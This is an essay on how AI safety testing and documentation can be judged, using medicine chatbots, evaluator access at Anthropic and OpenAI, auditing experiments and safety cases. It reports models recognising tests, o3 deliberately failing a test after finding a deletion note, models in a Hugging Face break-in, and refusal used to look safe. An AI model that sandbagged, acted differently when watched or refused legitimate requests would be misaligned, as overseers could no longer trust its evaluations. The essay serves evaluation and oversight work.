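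The difference affects how the medicine company should spend its next week of testing. If the assistant answers the same question erratically, repeating questions will reveal it. A question that produces a harmful answer in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. But 3,000 answers to 300 questions still cover only 300 questions, so if some subjects are much riskier than others, the company needs new questions.

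Even generalised accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the test. If the testers asked only about adults' doses, and only in English, no statistical method can make the results evidence about how the system answers questions in Polish about children's doses.

### When the test measures the wrong thing

The assistant could have avoided harmful answers, and got a perfect score in this test, by telling everyone to ask a doctor. But a customer who has just taken too many tablets needs to hear that it is an emergency.

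*RefusalBench* (2026) found a similar problem in tests that ask models about biological research. Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate but could barely tell dangerous requests from legitimate ones. Grok 4.20 refused roughly half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 but was better at refusing the right requests. *RefusalBench* measured this with Youden's J, which is the share of dangerous requests refused minus the share of legitimate requests refused. A model scores zero if it refuses every request or none.

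A safety test needs harmless questions as well as dangerous ones. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) makes this point about requests in code, which attackers use to get past a model's safeguards. One small model refused 99% of harmful coded requests. It might have recognised the harm, or it might have refused anything in code, and only testing it with harmless coded requests could show which.

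The same research lists ten defects, six of which made models look safer than they were. For example, an AI judge counted an answer as a refusal when the model had merely repeated the coded text. Such mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time, because a broken safety test tends to show that no attack succeeded, and few people look for bugs when the result is good. Testers can check the scoring software by planting harmful answers in the results. If the software doesn't flag them, its count of zero failures is not evidence that the model is safe.

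Even when a test asks the right questions, its result depends on how the answers are marked. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), the share of answers from Google's Gemini that counted as unsafe rose from 6.4% to 17.4% when a different AI judge marked the same answers. The two judges agreed 97.9% of the time on whether Gemini refused, but they disagreed about which of its answers were unsafe, which is what a regulator would want to know about the medicine app.

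A judge that misses failures also weakens the upper limit. If it catches a share $s$ of the harmful answers, the limit becomes

$$\frac{3}{n \times s}$$

The judge in the imaginary chatbot test probably caught only about half of the failures. With that judge, a clean result on 300 independent questions would give an upper limit on the failure rate of 2% instead of 1%. On the 30 templates, with a correlation of 0.5, the limit would be about 11%. The medicine company had pharmacists read every answer, which is one of the best things about its test, but it couldn't do that with three million answers.

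### The runs that nobody reports

A clean result means much less if the company tried several times to get it. Suppose the assistant really does give harmful answers to 1% of questions. A single test of 300 independent questions then has a 5% chance of coming out clean. If the company runs ten such tests with new questions each time and reports only the best, its chance of having a clean one to report is

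$$1-(1-0.05)^{10} \approx 0.40$$

or 40%. Nothing in the report on the successful test would be false.

Repairs can have a similar effect. If the first run produced four harmful answers about blood thinners and the developers fixed them, a clean second run on the same 300 questions would be little evidence of how the system would answer other questions from customers. Like the developers of the mole app, they would need new test cases.

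The company could also exclude unfavorable cases. If three of 300 answers are harmful and the company drops them because the questions were "unclear", the reported failure rate falls from 1% to zero. A regulator can check the test record for both exclusions and earlier runs.

Another defence is to test models on questions their developers can't see. NIST launched a programme that does this in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The medicine company could ask a university to write 300 questions and keep them secret until the day of the test. The company would also have to report the first result, whatever it was.

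### Models that recognise a test

The assistant may detect that the company is testing it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can recognize a test. They showed the models 746 transcripts of conversations and of agents at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked in several ways whether each interaction was a test.

The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model gives a random test transcript a higher "this is a test" score than a random transcript from real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. All these companies have since released stronger models, which may well be even better at recognizing tests.

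The transcripts from real use came from public collections, so they may not resemble the conversations in a particular company's app. The models' ratings also depended partly on writing style. Every model that Li and colleagues checked rated transcripts by one of Anthropic's Claude models as the most like real use, whether they came from a real user or a test. The researchers partly corrected for this. A bigger limitation for a regulator is that they told the models to look for a test, and did not measure whether models detect one unprompted or behave differently when they do.

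Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 200 harmful requests to 35 mostly small open models, which anyone can download. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, but with 13.2% when the researchers added that a grader would assess the answer. A model can therefore seem safer than it is when the test is easy to recognise as a test.

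Compliance fell slightly further, to 12.2%, when the models were told that the situation was real. This doesn't fit the simple explanation that models behave well only when watched. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model. Most differences for individual models were not statistically significant. Popular assistants also normally use much more capable models than these.

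Other results are mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they remarked on being in a test. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Evaluators can look for signs of recognition in the model's visible reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer, but the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that such monitoring is becoming less dependable.

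The medicine company can at least work out how bad the problem might be. Suppose the assistant recognised 240 of the 300 questions as a test and would have answered them safely for that reason alone. Only the other 60 would then be evidence of how it behaves with customers, and even if they were independent, the upper limit would be 3/60, or 5%. This assumption is pessimistic, but the company can't show that it's wrong without evidence on test recognition.

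Li and colleagues recommend reporting, alongside the results, how easily models recognise the test. The company could also build its questions from real customers' messages, with the customers' consent, and keep the spelling mistakes. If the evaluators still can't tell whether good behaviour would continue after release, they should say so, because that is more useful to a regulator than a pass that leaves out the problem. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

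### Testers who stop too early

The testers asked each question once, politely, in a new conversation, but customers are more persistent. One may claim that a doctor approved a double dose and say they have forgotten how many tablets that was. Another may ask the dangerous question after half an hour of harmless ones. A test without such attempts shows only how the assistant responds to people who don't press it for an unsafe answer.

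Weak elicitation is an even bigger problem when a provider claims that a model *can't* do something. While a success proves that the model has the ability, a failure may only mean that the testers used the wrong instructions or tools, or that the model didn't try. O'Brien describes a 2025 test in which OpenAI's o3 came across a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers to a chemistry test and then deliberately failed it.

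Li and colleagues found that their results depended heavily on the choice of instructions. Questions that brought out one model's ability to recognise tests could leave another model close to guessing. Using the same questions for every model lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst of their 12 models. The lower score would have seemed to reflect only the model's ability, when it was partly due to the questions.

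A regulator can ask how the results changed as the testers tried harder. Suppose the medicine company hires experts to provoke harmful answers, and they have found none by the end of the first day, three by the end of the second and nine by the end of the fifth. They would probably find more in a second week, so the company shouldn't treat nine as the total. If the count stays at nine through another two weeks of new approaches, the experts may have found most of what people with their skills can find. In Li and colleagues' study, scores stopped improving once they combined about five to seven questions per model, which similarly suggested that they had done enough.

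The company should calculate the failure rate from ordinary questions, which help to estimate how often customers will get harmful answers by accident. It should leave out experts' deliberate attempts to get such answers, because experts looking for trouble are not a random sample of customers. It should report those attempts separately, with the number of hours and the methods, because they help to show what someone could get on purpose.

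### Joining the evidence to the claim

The clean test can't support a national release. With 30 templates and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the result is consistent with up to 50,000 harmful answers a day, even setting aside the other problems. It might support a smaller release, such as a three-month trial with 200 questions a day, in which a pharmacist approves each answer before the customer sees it.

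A safety case sets out that argument. The company starts with its main claim and breaks it into smaller claims that all have to be true. It then gives evidence for each one and explains why that evidence is good enough. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms, where no standard list of tests could cover every design.

The claim here is that the assistant is safe enough for the supervised trial:

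| Step | What has to be true | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The trial uses the version that the company tested. | Version logs, and a written promise from the supplier not to change the model |
| 2 | On questions like those in the test, no more than about 5% of the assistant's drafts are harmful. | No harmful answers to 300 questions from 30 templates, with an assumed correlation of 0.5 |
| 3 | Customers will ask similar questions. | The templates cover the 30 most common subjects in last year's calls to a pharmacy helpline. |
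| 4 (weakest) | The pharmacists will stop nearly all the harmful drafts. | They are qualified, but nobody has measured how many they stop. |
| 5 | The company will notice if the argument is wrong and end the trial. | A second pharmacist reviews all answers every evening. One harmful answer to a customer ends the trial. |

A pharmacist's approval of each answer does not guarantee safety, though without the table a reader could easily assume it does. At the 5% limit, up to ten of the assistant's 200 daily drafts would be harmful, and a pharmacist who has approved 60 good answers in a row may start to skim.

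The company can strengthen this step with little extra work. Before the trial, it could mix 100 harmful drafts into the pharmacists' normal work without telling them which ones. If they stop all 100, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 3% for the share they miss. Even with both rates at their upper limits, ten harmful drafts a day would lead to about two harmful answers a week reaching customers. This calculation works only if the planted drafts are as hard to spot as the assistant's own mistakes. The company would learn very little from planting obvious ones, such as advice to take 50 tablets.

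Two harmful answers a week may still be too many. A safety case can't establish what rate is acceptable, but unlike the claim that the assistant "is safe", it gives the regulator a number to accept or reject.

### Writing the case against

The main objection to safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias. A team whose job is to argue that a product is safe will look for evidence that it is safe, and will tend to read ambiguous results in its favour. The format can make this worse, because a neat table with every box filled looks rigorous even when the evidence is thin, and it leads the reader to follow the company's reasoning. An official review found that the people who prepared the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military plane, had assumed the plane was safe.

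One reply is to require a written counter-argument. The company gives someone the same logs and the job of arguing that the assistant is *not* safe enough. The regulator gets both documents, along with the company's answer to each point. For the medicine assistant, the counter-argument might read:

Most callers to the helpline were over 60, but most of the app's users are parents, who will ask about children. Only one template in 30 mentions a child. All the test questions were single messages in tidy English, so the assistant may have recognised them as a test. In a rehearsal, the pharmacists spent an average of eight seconds on each draft, which is not enough time to check a dose.

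The safety case includes none of these points, although the company had all the information. The first point also suggests that step 3 may be weaker than step 4, which the company marked as the weakest.

A counter-argument can also be a formality. The company could pick an author who raises only small problems, or dismiss serious ones in a sentence. The regulator can judge this partly by what the company changed in response, as with a bank's validators. For example, the medicine company could block questions about children until it has tested them, add long conversations to the test and limit how many drafts a pharmacist handles in an hour. If it instead replies that its pharmacists are experienced professionals, the regulator should ask for the 100 planted drafts before the trial begins.

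## Having the documents checked by someone independent

The medicine company chose who wrote the case against its own assistant, and nothing stopped it from choosing someone lenient. The same problem arises with every document in a technical file, so a regulator needs to know who checked each one, who paid for the check, and how much the checker could see.

### Four ways to check a file

The company that sells the CV tool checks its own file, which the AI Act allows under internal control. It knows the product best, but the person who signs the declaration also wants to start selling. Under Article 99, a provider that gives an authority misleading information faces a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its turnover, and for a small company the limit is the lower of the two. If the CV company has a turnover of €5 million, it risks a fine of up to €50,000. If someone discovers that it broke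 the high-risk rules themselves, the fine could be up to 3% of turnover, or €150,000.

A bank has a model checked by an employee who did not build it. She can read abandoned drafts and question the developers, which an outsider can rarely do. Her bosses can still overrule her, so the check depends on the independence and standing that bankers call effective challenge. Publishing her review would make it harder to ignore. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that harmful independent action by Anthropic's models was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published two reviews alongside the report, one by its own staff and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

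A maker of face recognition systems may have to hire a notified body, an independent assessor designated under EU law. The maker chooses the body and pays its fees, so a strict body risks losing clients to a lenient one.

The provider can't choose its inspector at a public authority such as the FDA, and lying to a US federal agency is a crime. But public inspectors usually know the product least well and have many other files to read.

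| Who checks | What they can see | Who can overrule them | If the papers are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider itself | Everything | The provider's managers | A fine, if an authority finds out |
| A reviewer inside the firm | Nearly everything | Senior managers | Discipline for staff, and possibly action by a supervisor |
| A checker whom the firm pays | The file, and more on request | Nobody directly, but the firm may hire someone else next time | Loss of the certificate. Whether the checker has to compensate victims depends on national law |
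| A public inspector | Whatever the law lets them demand | The head of the agency, or a court | Fines or prosecution |

### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay the checker comes from audits of factory pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report the results to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there with 473 plants.

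Plants in the control group went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other plants, the researchers changed three things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool of money.
- They sent independent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, which they called back-checks.

In the second year they also paid the auditors more for accurate readings.

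The old system produced mostly false reports. Auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but the back-checks found that 59% were. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditors worked for both groups of plants, and they reported more honestly only where the new rules applied, so the difference came from their incentives rather than their skill or character.

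The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, where a standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ from one another. The worst polluters made most of the cuts. The reduction matters most to a regulator, because more honest reporting would do little good if the plants kept polluting as before.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them all together. It also depended on a measurement that a second person could repeat at the same chimney. An AI regulator could copy this by assigning evaluators from an approved list, paying them from a charge on all providers, and having someone else re-mark a random sample of the answers. That would require the raw logs and an exact record of the model version.

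The small number of AI companies makes back-checks less of a deterrent. Suppose an authority repeats one report in five. An auditor who falsifies ten reports has a chance of

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

or 89%, of having at least one of them repeated. An evaluator who writes a single report on a single laboratory faces a chance of only 20%. With perhaps 15 providers of the most capable models, the authority could afford to back-check part of every report, and it probably should.

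### The implants that passed on paper

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants. EU law required a notified body to assess them, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company. TÜV Rheinland reviewed PIP's quality system and its design file, in which PIP described an approved medical gel. Between 1998 and 2008 the inspectors visited the factory eight times, always with advance notice. They never inspected PIP's business records or had an implant tested.

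For much of that time, PIP was filling implants with a cheaper industrial silicone, and its staff hid the evidence from the inspectors. The paperwork looked fine because it described a different product. In March 2010, after reports of an unusually high number of ruptures, officials from the French medical products agency went to the factory and discovered the fraud. By then, at least 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A French court later sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

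Many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, argued that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the wrong silicone. In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union held in her case that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court left the question of compensation to national law, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim that June.

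French judges were harder on TÜV Rheinland. In 2018 France's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation, pointed out that PIP had bought far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent. The French approach seems better, because an inspector who reads only the design file will seldom find evidence that the file is false, which in PIP's case was in its invoices.

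The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 now requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples. Annex VII of the AI Act provides for periodic audits but doesn't mention unannounced ones. An AI provider could commit a version of PIP's fraud by having the notified body assess one model and selling access to a cheaper one. To catch this, an inspector could open an account as an ordinary customer, send 50 of the questions from the technical file, and compare the answers with the logs.

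### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice normally have to bring in outside evaluators for their most capable models, but they choose the evaluators themselves. Until recently, these evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught problems like the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research is an evaluator and would benefit from more access, but its argument is sound, because nobody can tell from a finished model whether the company's monitoring covered all the earlier versions.

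In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give a team of outside evaluators "employee-like access", and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise that month.

Anthropic began with METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says Anthropic expects evaluators, among other things, to hold no shares in the company they evaluate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its first assessment under the new arrangement, although Anthropic let METR use its models free of charge.

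Anthropic can require METR to redact confidential information but can't stop METR from publishing, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Older terms let Anthropic veto an entire review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under those terms, though Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything. Still, a reader of a favourable review written under those terms can't be sure that an unfavourable one would have been published.

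OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations, each with a limited task:

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and later its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities, but the first phase covers one run |
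| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks, starting in early December |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the arrangement in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. It doesn't pay Transluce, though it covers the computing costs. Transluce controls its report's conclusions, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will test at least one of them.

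That last restriction is hard to defend on safety grounds, since the models in the Hugging Face break-in caused the damage during an internal test. But Transluce may publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report, so someone other than OpenAI's managers will read the missing passages.

Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticised the assessments' narrow scopes and pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI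 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise, which seems fair. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Apollo Research said in December that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, which could prevent a firm answer to either of the pilot's main questions.

There is a more basic criticism of all these arrangements. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the question with "No". METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it has given. The comparison with banks is weak on this last point,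 because a bank can't send a government examiner home. (Government examiners can fail too, as the OCC did with JPMorgan.)

### Not yet by a factor of two

METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports gives some idea of what a check without legal authority can achieve. Anthropic publishes these reports to explain why it considers its models' risks acceptable. One section covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research so much that people lose track of the research.

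In May, METR (2026) published a review of that section in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used Claude Opus 4.6 and concluded that the risk was very low. METR found that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests of the model, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. A regulator could make the same distinction, because a provider can be right that its product is safe and still submit documents that don't show it.

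The August report led to a more serious problem. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR could read. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

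The public sentence, "not yet by a factor of 2", could be literally true, since 1.97 is less than two, but most readers would probably imagine something like 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told them more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own threshold for an early warning.

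The review made the August report less reassuring but more useful as evidence. Before the review, an official could have taken the report as a sign that the threshold was still some way off. Afterwards, the official had a reason to ask Anthropic for the calculation. Careful reading would not have revealed the problem, because the doubts were in a version that the public couldn't see. The best answer to Gyges is that METR, even if it is too close to Anthropic and unable to give it orders, published a finding that the company had left out.

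### The evidence that readers can't see

METR published a separate study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. From August to October, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people read internal data and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 times or three times would not surprise them. The team was not unanimous.

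Most readers can't check this judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

The reason is plausible. If Anthropic has found a way to do research twice as fast, its competitors would like to know how, and anyone worried about the speed of AI development shouldn't want them to find out. But the reason is also convenient for Anthropic, which would have a commercial motive to hide the same information. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

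METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. This shows readers where the gaps are, which is more than most system cards do. But without the evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgement, so the criticisms of its independence matter more.

A regulator doesn't have to rely on the public version. EU confidentiality rules protect what a company sends to the AI Office, so wanting to keep secrets from competitors is no reason to withhold them from the Office. If two officials read the redacted passages and reported only whether these supported METR's conclusion, their report would give the public useful information while revealing almost nothing to other AI companies.

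### Whether staff speak freely

Outside evaluators depend heavily on employees to tell them where to look. They also depend on employees to write candid documents, and an engineer who expects trouble for writing "our monitor missed this" may choose vaguer words or write nothing.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

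The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He considered talking to METR part of his job. The three also wrote that Balesni, who worked with other companies on making sure AI systems can be monitored, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

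OpenAI has not explained publicly what information the three mishandled, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A company can have good reasons to punish a leak, and inviting evaluators in doesn't mean employees may share anything they like. But the dismissals may affect other employees regardless of who is right. The three researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement. Anyone at OpenAI now has a reason to ask a lawyer before answering a question from METR.

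The terms for OpenAI's assessors could make this worse. According to NPR, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Someone who wanted to report a problem with their own manager might well give up at that point. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule keeps rumours out of the reports and may make approved employees more relaxed, but it also lets OpenAI block an inconvenient fact that Apollo can't prove another way. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

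California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or colleagues with the power to investigate, but it doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR. A law that relies on outside evaluators should probably protect reports to them too. Companies could help by giving every employee a written list of what they may tell an evaluator without asking first.

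### Evidence that a company has to hand over

An authority that can compel evidence depends less on a company's goodwill. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, used this power on OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the agency. The news site Axios, which first reported the demands, wrote that the FTC also planned to make top AI executives testify about their products.

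The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive business practices rather than enforcing a safety standard for AI models, so it wants the marketing materials as well as the safety records. In its covering letter, the imaginary chatbot provider called the product "safe for the public", but its test record suggested that the chatbot had missed the provider's own minimum refusal rate. Together, the two documents could support a case for deception, even though each looks harmless alone.

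Evidence that the FTC compels has advantages over evidence that an invited evaluator collects. The company can't limit the questions to one training run, although it can ask the FTC or a court to narrow a demand. Someone has to certify under oath that the company has produced what the FTC asked for, and an executive who knowingly lies in sworn testimony commits a crime. The FTC can also question people the company would not have approved.

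But a subpoena can't produce the results of a test that nobody ran. It also arrives late, in this case about three months after the Hugging Face break-in became public. And companies that expect subpoenas may tell staff to write less down, which would leave both regulators and the companies' own safety teams worse informed. Rules that require specific records, such as the AI Act's signed test reports and logs, limit the incentive to write less down because a missing record is itself a breach.

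The FTC also plans to send demands to outside AI organisations, according to the Axios report. The FTC has not named them publicly, but evaluators would be an obvious choice. If METR still has notes on the evidence that Anthropic redacted, the FTC could try to obtain them, or it could ask Anthropic if METR left everything on the company's computers. The public would probably not see the material either way, because the law keeps most of what the FTC collects in an investigation confidential unless the agency uses it in a legal case.

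## Finding out whether documentation duties make products safer

A company that expects an inspector may improve its records without improving its product. Critics of documentation rules think this happens often. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power argued that many audits examine an organisation's system for checking its work instead of the work itself. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman found that employers responded to civil rights laws by writing anti-discrimination policies and setting up complaints offices, and that courts came to treat these as signs of compliance without asking how well they worked. She called such compliance symbolic.

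The charge against an AI provider would be that it writes documents because a rule requires them, that officials check only whether the documents exist, and that the product stays the same. The last part matters most, because if the product does get safer, it hardly matters that the provider only wanted to satisfy an inspector.

Defenders reply that a company can't describe how its product fails without looking for failures, and that it may fix what it finds. Coglianese and Crum mention an experimental hiring algorithm that Amazon abandoned when it became clear that the algorithm recommended too many men. It had learned from past applications, most of them from men. The case shows that looking for failures can change a company's decision. But no audit law had made Amazon look, so the case doesn't show that companies need a legal duty to do so.

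Records also make rules easier to enforce, because an inspector may struggle to prove that a provider was careless but can easily show that it skipped a test it had promised to run. Companies also usually know their products better than officials do. Coglianese and Crum compare rules that let companies do the planning to a dog's leash, which lets the dog explore but protects other people only if someone holds the handle.

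Both sides are making claims about what companies do, and researchers have tested those claims in older industries.

### Factories that had to write plans

In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws requiring factories to review their production and set their own goals and procedures for reducing toxic chemicals. These laws resembled the one in Massachusetts, which required firms to write a plan but not to follow it. If the critics are right, such laws should have had no effect.

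Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 plants in states with and without these laws. Plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases more than the others did, and were more likely to change their production to create less waste. A nationwide change, such as a cheaper and cleaner solvent, would have affected both groups, so it can't easily explain the difference.

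The study has two weaknesses. States that pass planning laws may also discourage pollution in other ways, and the figures come from the Toxics Release Inventory, to which plants report their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A plant under pressure might cut its pollution, or it might just choose an estimation method that gives a lower figure. The Gujarat experiment, where auditors reported far fewer violations than there were, makes this a serious concern. Still, Bennear's result is hard to reconcile with the claim that planning duties never change anything.

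A later study, published by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in 2012, looked at what inspectors do with the plans. It was the first evaluation of a California rule that requires employers to have a written injury prevention programme and to carry it out by looking for and fixing hazards, investigating injuries and training staff.

About 25% of the state's safety inspections ended with a citation under this rule. In 80% of those cases, the inspector cited only the section that requires a written programme. In the other 20%, or about 5% of all inspections, the inspector cited the employer for failing to do the things a programme is supposed to describe. Those employers' injury rates fell by more than 20% over the two years after the inspection.

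According to Medical Xpress (2012), RAND found that the rule reduced injuries only at these businesses. John Mendeloff, the study's lead author, called the effects "real, but not very large". He thought they weren't larger mainly because inspectors often read the employer's document and didn't investigate further.

Some of the 20% may have been luck, since injuries would probably have fallen anyway if inspectors tended to visit businesses after an unusually bad year. Two years is also too short to show whether the improvement lasted. Even so, people seem to have got hurt less often when inspectors checked whether the employer had fixed its hazards, though the critics were about right about inspections that checked for a document.

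Pennsylvania has a similar scheme, which gives employers an insurance discount if they set up a certified safety committee. Liu, Burns and colleagues (2008), in *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program*, found that injury rates at participating firms fell no faster than at other firms. Among participants, though, rates fell more at firms that complied well than at those that complied badly. Liu and colleagues think the committees probably prevent injuries, but that too few firms ran them properly to affect the overall result. That's plausible, but firms that run a good committee may also be better managed in other ways.

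### An aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance plane caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Leaked fuel had touched an exposed hot pipe, as Haddon-Cave (2017) told nuclear engineers in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*.

The Nimrod had a safety case. *The Nimrod Review*, the official inquiry into the crash, reports that BAE Systems, a defence manufacturer, wrote it with a team at the Ministry of Defence, and that another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser (Haddon-Cave, 2009). The work took four years, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*. On paper, the Nimrod had nearly everything a regulator could want: a structured argument, a list of hazards and an outside check.

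Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the explanation: the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case therefore became a box-ticking exercise and missed the most serious dangers. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the crash.

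Some of the problems were visible in the documents themselves. When BAE Systems presented its work as finished, it still listed about 40% of the hazards as open and had left about 30% unclassified. A reader who knew nothing about fuel pipes could have noticed this by counting the entries in the list.

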